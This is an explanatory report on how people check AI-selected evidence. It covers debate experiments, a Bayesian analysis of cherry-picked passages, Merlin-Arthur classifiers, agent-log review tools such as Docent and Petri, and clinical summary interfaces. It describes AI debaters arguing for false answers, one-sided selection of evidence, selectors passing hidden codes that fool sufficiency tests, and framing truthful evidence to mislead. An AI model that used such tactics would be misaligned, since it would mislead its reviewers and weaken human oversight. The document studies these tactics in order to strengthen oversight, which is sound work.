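With correct advice, the boxes led to clearly better diagnoses than the examples. With incorrect advice, the difference was small and could be due to chance, but each physician received only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Physicians also spent less time on advice that came with boxes and agreed with it faster, whether it was right or wrong. Their faster agreement with wrong advice is worrying because a box should make it easier to notice that the suggested pneumonia isn't there.

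Accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on the kind of explanation. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell by about 69 percentage points with boxes and 59 with examples. Wrong advice was assigned to cases at random, so harder X-rays can't explain the drop. Looking at the image first evidently didn't protect the physicians, although, unlike Kunar's participants, they didn't have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

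The experiment compared two kinds of explanation but had no group that received advice alone. Even if boxes are no worse than examples when the advice is wrong, they might therefore still be worse than no explanation. The experiment also didn't vary the quality of the boxes separately from the advice. That would require correct diagnoses with misplaced boxes, and incorrect diagnoses with boxes around a real abnormality. The results would help show whether physicians check the evidence, and so reject a correct diagnosis because its box is misplaced, or mostly ignore the box.

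### Box size as a sign of confidence

In the same experiment, the boxes fitted the abnormality closely when the tool displayed 80% to 94% confidence and more loosely when it displayed 65% to 79%. When the advice was correct, internal and emergency physicians did better with boxes than with examples only at the higher confidence level, and radiologists only at the lower one. Because the percentage and the fit of the box changed together, it is impossible to tell which of them the physicians responded to. The researchers assigned the confidence at random, so a tight box was no more likely to be right than a loose one.

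The older mammography software in the British study did the opposite, using larger marks for more suspicious areas. A radiologist who learned on that system could mistake a loose box, which signals doubt, for a strong warning. A box may also be large because the lesion is large. The software in Gommers's study is clearer because it gives each suspicious region a number.

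## Theory and experiments on AI systems that choose their own evidence

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers or a search formula chose what to mark. When the AI system that produced an answer also chooses the evidence for it, the reviewer has to consider what the system would have shown her if the answer were wrong. If it could have found equally convincing passages for a wrong answer, she learns almost nothing from the ones she was shown, even if every one is genuine and accurately quoted.

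### Three favourable passages out of 20

Suppose a file has 20 passages that bear on a claim. Each passage has a 60% chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Once the truth of the claim is fixed, the passages are independent of one another. The reviewer initially gives the claim a 50% probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 1.

First, suppose software draws three passages at random and all three favour the claim. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 if the claim is true and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the reviewer multiplies her odds by the ratio of the two chances:

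0.216 / 0.064 = 3.375

Her odds are now about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 3.375 / (3.375 + 1) = 77%.

Suppose an AI system reads the whole file and shows three favourable passages whenever at least three exist. The reviewer may see the same passages as before, but she learns only that the file contains at least three favourable ones. To find the chance of that, she can add the chances of no, one and two favourable passages and subtract the total from 1. For example, there are 190 ways to pick two passages out of 20, so if the claim is false, the chance of exactly two favourable passages is 190 × 0.4² × 0.6¹⁸ = 0.0031.

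| Favourable passages in the file | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 0.0000003 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.000005 | 0.0031 |
| 3 or more | 0.999995 | 0.9964 |

The ratio is now 0.999995 / 0.9964, or about 1.004, so the reviewer should stay at about 50%. The AI would almost certainly have found three favourable passages whether the claim was true or false. If it showed fewer than three, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because this is about 700 times more likely when the claim is false, but it hardly ever happens.

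Other selection rules give very different results:

| How the reviewer came to see the passages | Factor | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of three, all favourable | 3.4 | 77% |
| The AI shows three favourable passages if it can, out of 20 | 1.004 | 50% |
| The same rule, with only five passages in the file | 2.15 | 68% |
| The AI shows ten favourable passages if it can, out of 20 | 3.6 | 78% |
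| Either of the first two, and she thinks they are equally likely | 1.15 | 53% |
| The AI counts both sides and shows three passages from the larger one | 5.9 | 86% |

Selected evidence is weaker when it comes from a long file, because the AI has more passages to choose from. Mild suspicion about how the AI chose also weakens the evidence a lot. A reviewer who thinks there is an even chance that the AI picked at random should raise their confidence only to 53%, because a random draw seldom produces three favourable passages out of three, while a one-sided selector nearly always does.

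The factor depends on the rule the AI uses to choose passages, even when the AI has no stake in the verdict and so no reason to hide unfavourable ones. If it picks at random, three favourable passages deserve the full factor of 3.4. If it reads everything and shows passages from the larger side, they deserve a higher factor, because the choice of side also depends on the 17 passages the reviewer hasn't seen. A search engine that looks for passages agreeing with a finished answer has no stake either, but it follows much the same rule as the one-sided AI, so its results deserve a factor close to 1.

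This pessimism has limits, because the factor covers only what the passages add. If the system is usually right, the answer itself may be good evidence, and the reviewer can take that into account without looking at the marks.

The passages in the example are also weak and interchangeable. A real file may contain a passage that would hardly ever exist if the claim were false, such as a signed order. Suppose each passage has a 5% chance of being such an order if the claim is true and a 0.01% chance if it is false. The chance that at least one of the 20 is an order is then 64% if the claim is true and 0.2% if it is false, a factor of about 320, so the order remains strong evidence even though the AI went looking for it. The doctor's order of 3 March is this kind of evidence for "warfarin was stopped on 3 March", but not for "the patient is off warfarin", because the same order would be in the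 record if a doctor had later restarted the drug.

### Two systems that choose against each other

One proposed remedy is to have a second system choose evidence for the other side. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge, with each system rewarded only if the judge picks its side. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

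"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI systems argue before a human judge about where someone should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of arguments about either place. If both systems are choosing their best replies, one line of argument is enough, because a system that had a better objection would have used it.

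The judge may have to check very little. For example, suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and how many there are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first system then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 divisions, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues show that a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE this way, but only problems in the smaller class NP by judging a single system's answer. The proof assumes that both systems play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final step.

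When a question is about a long document or a large image, the systems show the judge small pieces of it. Irving and colleagues stress that these pieces must be impossible to fake. For example, two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

OpenAI tested debate between AI systems on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise digits from six random non-black pixels. An honest system and a dishonest one took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the systems first declared which digit each was arguing for and then chose the pixels. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

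This judge had learned only from random pixels, so it presumably treated the chosen ones as random too. A reviewer who applies the factor of 3.4 to hand-picked passages makes the same mistake. The judge still did far better than it did with random pixels, even though a dishonest agent had chosen half of the pixels it saw.

An opponent wouldn't help with the file of 20 interchangeable passages. Each side would almost always find three passages, and the chance that both can do so is the same whether the claim is true or false, so the factor is exactly 1. Debate helps when some passages are much stronger than others, or when one passage answers another. The entry of 9 March in the surgeon's record is such a passage, and an opponent only has to reveal it.

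### Judges who see only quotations

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), two early studies of debate, both from 2022, found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Both used human debaters and judges, with one or two turns of debate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed longer debates and got a better result. The questions were about science-fiction stories around 28,000 characters long, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters had read the story, but the judge could see only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, up to 250 characters per debater in each round. Software checked that the quotations were word for word and highlighted them. A panel beside the debate listed them in story order, so the judge could see how they fitted together.

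In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one of the two answers. That answer was wrong half the time, and the judge knew it could be wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters and advisers, and also measured how well judges did without help.

| Judges and debaters | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
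|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | About 50%, to judge by their opening estimates |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | About 50%, to judge by their opening estimates |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Judges of human debates saw less of the story than judges with a single human adviser (3.5% instead of 5.8%), yet they were right more often. An opponent's failure to contradict a quotation seems to have helped judges more than extra quotations did. Dishonest human advisers fooled their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong judgements with an adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser. The most common problem in wrongly judged debates was that the honest side didn't use important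 evidence (46%). The 52% and 46% figures are rough because each is based on only about 25 wrong judgements.

Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced the single adviser only in June, and the participants changed in between. The difference between 84% and 74% is also only just significant (p = 0.04).

In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at misleading judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they could tell when it was misleading them. It also repeated quotations. These weaknesses explain why judges did as well with a single AI adviser as with a debate, but the result is weak evidence about current models.

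By 2024, AI debaters had become useful. To make them more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another model pick the one most likely to win. AI judges reached more correct verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when a single adviser was more persuasive. A vendor that trains one system to win approval for its answers is also making a single adviser more persuasive.

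The judges, who worked for an annotation company and had passed a test phase, made 953 judgements. They were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. As with the human debaters, judges' errors in debates usually happened because the side with the right answer chose its quotations badly.

### Controversial claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already held beliefs about the topic, unlike judges answering questions about a science-fiction story, who have no prior reason to prefer one answer. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether factual claims were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o as either two debaters or a single adviser. GPT-4o had reference sources and cited them.

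| | Accuracy before | After debate | Accuracy before | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points among people with mainstream beliefs, about as much as among the sceptics (7.0). The 15.2% improvement that the abstract reports for the mainstream group is the gap between their final accuracy with debate and with an adviser.

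The average for the single adviser combines two large effects that cancelled out. The published counts imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. People clearly responded to the adviser's case but couldn't tell a good case from a bad one. When the adviser argued against a judgement that was initially right, the judgement ended up wrong about half the time.

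In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated little-known technical developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

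The judges in the debate condition started well below chance, so part of their gain may be regression to the mean. Even 57.6% is not far above chance. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3% accuracy. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 1.0).

Results were mixed when AI models acted as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. A hospital therefore can't assume that a weaker model can stand in for a human judge.

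Unlike the reading experiments, these debates also had no private text that only the debaters could read and quote. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that in earlier work with weak AI judges, debate without such a text didn't significantly outperform asking the judge directly. The best results come from settings where each side can show the judge evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see and doesn't have to take on trust.

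Stronger AI systems may be harder to oversee whatever the method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger.

### Confirmation bias

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. Because an adviser that is wrong half the time is unrealistic, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people answers that were right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted every answer would score 75%. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence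 law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference could be due to chance, and neither group was more accurate than the model. The arguments made people more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. This result was exploratory and needs repeating, but it concerns the cases that matter most to a surgeon. Recchia and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues with AI judges, but those judges also did worse when the model was right.

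In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

On average, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who has read a plausible answer finds a web page that supports one of its steps and takes this as support for the whole answer. In the second wave, people could earn $15 for each correct answer, and the pattern remained.

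The list of research questions didn't help either. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction. When the AI under review also suggests how to check its work, its suggestions partly determine what the reviewer finds, and this can do harm even if the model is only bad at coming up with checks.

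Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen an answer, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. With ten people this could be luck, but seeing the AI's answer may have moved both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the AI's own score of 75%.

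The study did not include the most direct test, a group that researched the question before seeing the AI's answer. Misleading web pages might also explain some of the extra confidence. Still, a reviewer's own search can't be relied on to correct a one-sided selection if she starts it after reading the AI's case. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test, with human judges and a modern model that chose which answer to defend, in which an oversight method beat this simple arrangement.

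### A helpful selector and a hostile one

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) treats the choice of evidence as a formal game. Arthur is a classifier that receives only a small part of each input. Merlin has access to the whole input and picks the part that will help Arthur classify it correctly.

If Merlin and Arthur learn together, they can develop a code. Suppose Merlin marks a comma in every record where the doctor stopped warfarin and a full stop where the doctor continued it. Every record contains both, so neither is evidence of the doctor's decision, yet Arthur can reach 100% accuracy by looking only at which one is marked. The marks would pass a sufficiency test but be useless to the surgeon. The paper gives a similar example with text, in which Merlin uses the word "The" to signal a negation.

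A hostile selector can defeat the code by marking a comma in a record where the doctor continued warfarin, so that Arthur wrongly answers "stopped". To avoid this, Arthur has to ignore commas and decline to answer when the marked text isn't good enough evidence. Merlin then has to send something that the hostile selector can't find in records where the drug was continued, such as a doctor's order to stop it. Evidence is convincing when a determined opponent would have trouble finding it for the opposite claim, which is also why the signed order survived selection in the calculation.

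The paper considers another safeguard, in which Merlin sends the marked part to Arthur and the rest of the input to an opponent, who also tries to classify it. Merlin aims for marks that let Arthur succeed while the opponent does no better than chance. This resembles the test for comprehensiveness, and Merlin can defeat it with a code as well. In the counterexample, every feature appears equally often in both classes, so no single feature is informative. Arthur still classifies perfectly because he can infer the class from which features Merlin selects, while the opponent does no better than chance on the rest.

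This kind of protection is limited because Arthur learns to resist only the tricks that the hostile selector finds. A person in Arthur's place also gets tired and makes mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Each application has to supply these two rates, and few hospitals know either one for their own staff. If the rates were 10% and 5%, for example, up to 15% of false claims could survive one check.

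### Changes to the design

A developer who can't rule out one-sided selection of evidence can limit the damage in several ways. Experiments with people have tested some of these methods better than others.

| Change | Prevents | Leaves | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-quotation check | Invented or altered quotations | Genuine quotations that mislead | Part of the debate experiments, but not compared with its absence |
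| Surrounding context on demand | Cuts that change the meaning | Contrary evidence elsewhere | Indirect, from studies where people could open the source |
| Second selector for counter-evidence | Silence about the other side | Weak, trivial or missed objections | Several debate experiments |
| Reviewer's own search | Complete control by the AI | Confirmation bias and lack of time | The confirmation-bias study |
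| Display of unmarked input | Omissions that nobody can see | Long lists, and gaps in the list | PaperTrail, which lowered trust but not reliance |
| Rule that the model can't influence | Cherry-picking | Evidence that the rule doesn't cover | Indirect, from the CSIRO study |
| Selection by people's sense of relevance | Marks on distracting input | Hidden signs that the AI relied on something odd | Two experiments |

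In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges couldn't read the story being debated. Software compared each of the debaters' quotations with the story and labelled it verified if it matched exactly and unverified if it didn't. The judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater could have invented a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judges would have had no way to detect it.

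Khan and colleagues ran debates with arguments only, quotations only, and both. AI judges were least accurate with arguments only and most accurate with quotations only, which suggests that the arguments mainly helped whichever side was wrong. This fits the CSIRO result that people caught more errors with passages than with a written explanation. Some AI judges also treated unverified quotations as real despite their instructions. A hurried person might do the same, so software should probably remove quotations that fail verification instead of just labelling them.

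The check doesn't change the calculation at the start of this section, because all three passages there were genuine. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a system can also use framing to influence how someone interprets truthful evidence, without stating anything false. For example, if the system introduced the order of 3 March with "As the team had long planned", the surgeon would be less likely to wonder whether the decision was temporary.

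An interface can show surrounding context on demand. If clicking on "stop warfarin" opens the whole entry, the surgeon will see that the doctor wanted to restart the drug after the biopsy. But the AI still chooses which entry she opens. The 9 March entry is several pages further on, so even a large excerpt around the marked words wouldn't include it. An AI that has several true passages to choose from can also pick one whose surroundings raise no doubts.

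Showing the context only on demand is also a weakness, since people in the citation experiments often didn't click. Displaying it from the start would avoid that problem, at least for short entries.

**A second selector that looks for counter-evidence.** The developer rewards a second system for finding passages that count against the answer. When it finds nothing, the reviewer learns something from that as well, provided it is good at searching. Suppose 10% of summaries leave out an entry that would change the surgeon's mind, and the second system finds 80% of such entries. If it reports nothing, the risk falls to about 2%:

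(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022

If the system finds only 30% of the contrary entries, the risk is still 7%. The hospital can measure the share it finds by adding contrary entries to old records and counting how many the system reports.

A system rewarded for every objection will always find one, and the surgeon will soon stop reading its objections. Debate rewards a system only for changing the judge's verdict, which discourages trivial objections but encourages persuasive bad ones. The two systems may also miss the same evidence. If both are copies of a model that doesn't recognise Marevan as a brand of warfarin, neither will report that a doctor prescribed warfarin on 9 March.

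**The reviewer's own search.** A search box lets the surgeon look for "warfarin" without relying on the AI's selection, and the results would include the restart. Search works best when she knows what to type and the record is small enough to search thoroughly. Given Recchia and colleagues' results, it would make sense to let her search before the summary appears, or to suggest a search for the opposite conclusion, such as "warfarin restarted". Both ideas still need testing, and searching first would lose much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

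**A display of what the AI left unmarked.** Under the sentence about warfarin, the screen could show "1 of 9 entries that mention warfarin marked" and list the other eight, newest first. The surgeon would see the restart at the top of the list. This changes the calculation at the start of the section, because a reviewer who knows that three passages favour a claim and 17 don't will give little weight to the three.

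For a common term, the list could be hundreds of lines long. If the AI shortens it by deciding which unmarked passages are relevant, it can leave out an unfavourable passage just as easily as it could leave that passage unmarked in the first place. PaperTrail's list of omitted claims was incomplete, which is a milder form of this problem.

The hospital could set a rule in advance that every statement about a drug comes with the latest entry that names the drug. The answering model can't influence this rule, so it can't cherry-pick. The rule has to be tailored to the question. A random sample would restore the factor of 3.4 in the calculation, but three random paragraphs from a record of 200 have only a 1.5% chance of including the one that records the restart.

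A search formula can still depend on the model, even when the vendor didn't train the formula. If it searches for text that resembles the finished answer, as in the CSIRO study, the model's wording determines what it finds. Searching with the surgeon's question, "Is the patient on warfarin?", removes that influence. Any fixed rule will still miss what its designers didn't foresee, such as an entry that reads "resume previous blood thinner".

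**Selection by people's sense of relevance.** *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that people who explain something rarely list every cause and instead choose the ones they expect to matter to the listener. The researchers first ask people to pick out the relevant input in a small set of examples. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people would find relevant in new examples. The software then prioritizes the parts of the original explanation that fit the prediction.

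Lai and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 118 and 161 people, who used AI advice to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The AI's explanation highlighted the words that had influenced it. In the first experiment, participants chose the words they considered relevant or criticised the AI's choices. In the second, a panel of similar people made the choices. The researchers found evidence that the selective highlights improved decisions and reduced overreliance when the AI was wrong. Participants also felt they understood the model better. Some of the benefits in the first experiment came from being able to give input at all, which also increased the workload.

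Overreliance may have fallen because wrong predictions often depend on irrelevant words. If the AI calls a bad review positive because of "the" and "hotel", and the software fades those words, the reader sees little support for the prediction and may notice "filthy" instead.

But the same filter can conceal how the model works. Suppose a model decides that patients are off warfarin whenever their records come from a particular ward. People wouldn't consider the ward's name relevant, so the software would fade it and emphasize any sentences about the drug that had only a small influence on the answer. The marks would look more sensible, but the surgeon would lose the clue that the model had wrongly relied on the ward's name. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a possible tension, because people seldom explain things to help others find flaws in their reasoning. Engineers looking for flaws in a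 model need to see the unfiltered marks.

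## Tool outputs, agent logs and systems in use

An agent may read an email, query a database, look at a web page and write itself a note about all three before it proposes anything. The reviewer then has to check a chain of tool outputs instead of one document, and the output that matters may be far back in the log. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* reports that a single transcript can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A transcript of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words, would take more than ten hours to read.

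### A refund based on three tool outputs

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles complaints, and an employee must approve every refund. The log for one complaint includes these steps:

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opened the customer's email | "The lid of the kettle is cracked. I would rather have a new lid than a refund." |
| 4 | Looked up order 5512 in the database | Price €84.00, refunded €0.00 |
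| 7 | Took a screenshot of the courier's tracking page | "Delivered 2 June. Parcel damaged." |
| 9 | Wrote a note | "Kettle damaged, courier confirms damage to parcel. €84 not yet refunded." |
| 12 | Proposed a refund of €84 and cited the note | |

Everything in the note is true, but it leaves out that the customer wants a new lid. An employee who clicks on the citation will see that the note agrees with the proposal, but the model wrote both, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that the proposal is right.

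Longer chains of rewriting make such losses more likely. If each rewriting has a 90% chance of keeping the customer's request, the chance that the request is kept through three rewritings is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Once the request is lost, the agent can't recover it unless it reads the email again.

The marks should therefore lead to the original tool outputs, and each type of output needs a different locator:

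| Evidence | Stored copy | Place in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Email, step 2 | The full text, with the message's permanent ID | Characters 1 to 33, about the cracked lid |
| Database row, step 4 | The query, the row it returned and the time, 10:05 | Order 5512, columns "price" and "refunded" |
| Screenshot, step 7 | The image, the web address and the time, 10:09 | A rectangle around the damage notice, in pixels of the stored image |

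The details needed to locate a piece of evidence depend on the file type. Brightwave, a software company, lists a page number and box coordinates for a PDF, a sheet name and cell range for a spreadsheet, and a path for JSON, a format for nested data.

The stored copies matter because the sources can change. By the time the employee opens the proposal at noon, the courier may have replaced its damage notice with "Claim under review". A link to the live tracking page would make it look as though the agent had invented the notice, whereas the stored copy shows what the agent read. A colleague on the phone may also have refunded the €84 by then. The stored copy would not show whether the shop still owes the money, so the software has to query the database again just before approval.

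Reviewers also need to know who or what wrote each log entry. Redpanda, whose Agentic Data Plane records agents' conversations, warns in its documentation that the agent supplies the name of the user it worked for and that nothing checks this name. Reviewers should be equally cautious about a line such as "manager approved the exception" unless the approval system wrote it. Missing entries can also mislead them. For example, conversations that Redpanda's product recorded before it began counting failed tool calls show no failures, even if some calls failed.

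### What the employee should see before approving

An approval screen for this refund could look like this:

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund €84.00 to the card used for order 5512. The shop can't reverse this. |
| Customer's email | Both sentences, with the first highlighted |
| Order | Refunded at 10:05: €0.00. Refunded now: €84.00. |
| Tracking page | The screenshot from 10:09 with a box around the notice, and a link to the live page |
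| Agent's note | The full text, labelled as the agent's own writing |
| Unmarked | Four other tool outputs and one failed call, each with a link |
| Choices | Approve, change, reject or send back for another check |

The employee can now see that the customer wants a new lid and that the shop has already paid, although the agent marked neither fact. The request is visible because the screen shows the whole email, and the payment is visible because the software repeats the database query under a rule the agent can't influence.

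The software should take the amount from the command it is about to run, not from the agent's description of that command. If the agent writes "€84" but the command contains 840, the employee needs to see 840.

Testing whether the agent used a particular output is harder than with a single document, because deleting the email could change what the agent does next. It might write to the customer and never propose an amount. Small changes are less disruptive. A tester could change the price in the stored row from €84 to €74, leave the note unchanged, and restart the agent from step 10. A proposal of €84 would suggest that the agent copies the amount from the note, and €74 that it takes it from the row. The tester should repeat this several times, because agents vary from run to run, and must disconnect the command that pays out money.

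### Docent

Developers who test agents may have thousands of logs, so they often have another model read the logs and link its findings to particular messages. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, works this way. Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that a user can ask why one version of a model fails more often than another and get a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

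Docent follows a plan that the user can inspect. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example with four steps:

1. A database query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A model reads each transcript and writes one or two sentences about the agent's mistakes.
3. A query collects the 100 summaries.
4. A model sorts the summaries into 5 to 10 categories.

The model in step 4 isn't given any transcripts. Transluce warns that each step can cite only what it received directly, not what earlier steps cited. A category of mistakes can therefore link to a summary, but the reader has to go back through the plan's earlier steps to reach the original messages, just as the employee has to look beyond the agent's note. Transluce still recommends summarising first when there is too much text, which is reasonable because a model can't process 100 long transcripts at once.

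According to Transluce's *Search and Clustering*, the software adds citation instructions to the model's prompt and displays the citations the model writes as clickable links. A user can have the model read only part of a log, such as the last five messages. Those messages keep their original numbers, so a link still opens the right place in the full transcript.

By default, the model sees the messages but not the metadata, which can include the task's score or the time of the first error, so its findings may omit something a reviewer would consider obvious. Transluce also cautions that a model asked to compare two logs is likely to report a difference even when there is no valid one, and advises using such comparisons to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. Correct links don't solve this problem, because they could lead to two real messages whose differences are unimportant.

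### Petri and Inspect

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, both generates logs and analyses them. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and talks to the model being tested, the target. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the judge copies out the passages it selects as important before writing its summary and its reasons for the scores.

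In Petri's *Transcript System*, a citation includes the message's ID, the exact quotation and its character position, plus the tool call and the argument if the quotation comes from one. The software records the position only "if found", so a citation can exist without a match in the transcript, and a viewer should clearly mark any that do. Character positions are also easy to get wrong. The documentation's own example gives positions 45 to 75 for a quotation of 32 characters, which would cut off the end. The numbers are only an illustration, but the same error in a real log could remove a word that changes the meaning, such as "not".

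Petri's auditor can undo part of a conversation and try something else, so one log may have several branches. The target has no access to abandoned branches, so a reader who finds two contradictory statements needs to know whether both were made in the same branch. Anthropic built its own viewer partly to show these branches and to separate the auditor's view of the conversation from the target's. At the time, the viewer in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, couldn't easily do either.

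Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic wanted to keep the tool independent of any single AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, a collaboration with the institute's Red Team. Its results open in Inspect's viewer. The judge scores up to 38 behaviours from 1 to 10, and its explanations link to the messages they cite. Readers can switch between the auditor's view and the target's.

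Petri also simulates the target's tools. If a Petri log contained the database row for order 5512, a reviewer could see what the target read, but there would be no real order to check it against.

### How often the links are right

There is little published evidence on whether these citations help. Anthropic reports that the judge invented far fewer details once it had to quote passages first, and that highlighted citations "dramatically sped up" the reading of transcripts. It describes the first result as qualitative and gives no figures for either. The people who read faster were the tool's developers, who knew what to look for. No public experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers catch more of a judge's mistakes when they have these citations.

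Docent users can add human labels to a set of runs and compare them with the model's verdicts. This measures whether the verdicts are right, but a model can reach the right verdict and still link to the wrong message. A separate test would have people open a random sample of links and record whether each passage exists and supports the finding. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 3% of links were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in 20.

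Even with perfect links, reviewers would need a test with planted incidents to find out what the judge overlooked. The choice of judge also matters, because Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family.

### Clinicians with clickable summaries

A medical record summary resembles these reports because it condenses many notes that the reader has no time to open. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tests an interface that would suit the surgeon well. Clicking any sentence in the summary opens the note it came from, scrolls to the matching line and highlights it.

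Forty-six medical students and doctors tried the system on two invented patient charts in video calls of about 30 minutes. They gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 gave a 9 or 10 and six gave a 6 or less. They liked having no citation numbers in the text, because they could read without interruption and check only what seemed important or surprising.

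The test took place between November 2023 and January 2024. Two of the three researchers work for Abstractive Health, which makes the software. The researchers were measuring usability, so they refined the summaries with clinicians beforehand and didn't count the errors participants caught. One participant said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary", as both views of evidence marks would predict.

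In each note, the software highlighted the one sentence most similar to the summary sentence, and labelled the match "verified" if the similarity score was at least 0.70. The researchers chose this threshold after clinicians had reviewed some matches, but did not formally validate it. As with any similarity search, a sentence labelled "verified" may not support the summary.

Parambath and colleagues report that participants found a single highlighted line sufficient. For the surgeon, that line would be the 3 March order. The restart is recorded in a different note, and nothing in the interface would prompt her to open it.

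### Sixteen researchers with their own questions

People who use general chatbots often have to find the evidence themselves. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for their own work. Each participant thought aloud for half an hour without knowing that the study was about checking.

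One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in academic format. Another followed a link to a missing page, and a third followed one to the wrong page. Some long answers cited at most five sources in the text but listed many more, 33 in one case. Other sources were real and had promising titles but didn't support the claims they were cited for.

Checking a real source was slow because participants usually had to open the paper and search for the right words. One searched for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and had to try again without "theory". Other participants' searches failed because the chatbot had rephrased the original. The exact location of the passage would have saved this work, but only one participant is described as getting even a page number.

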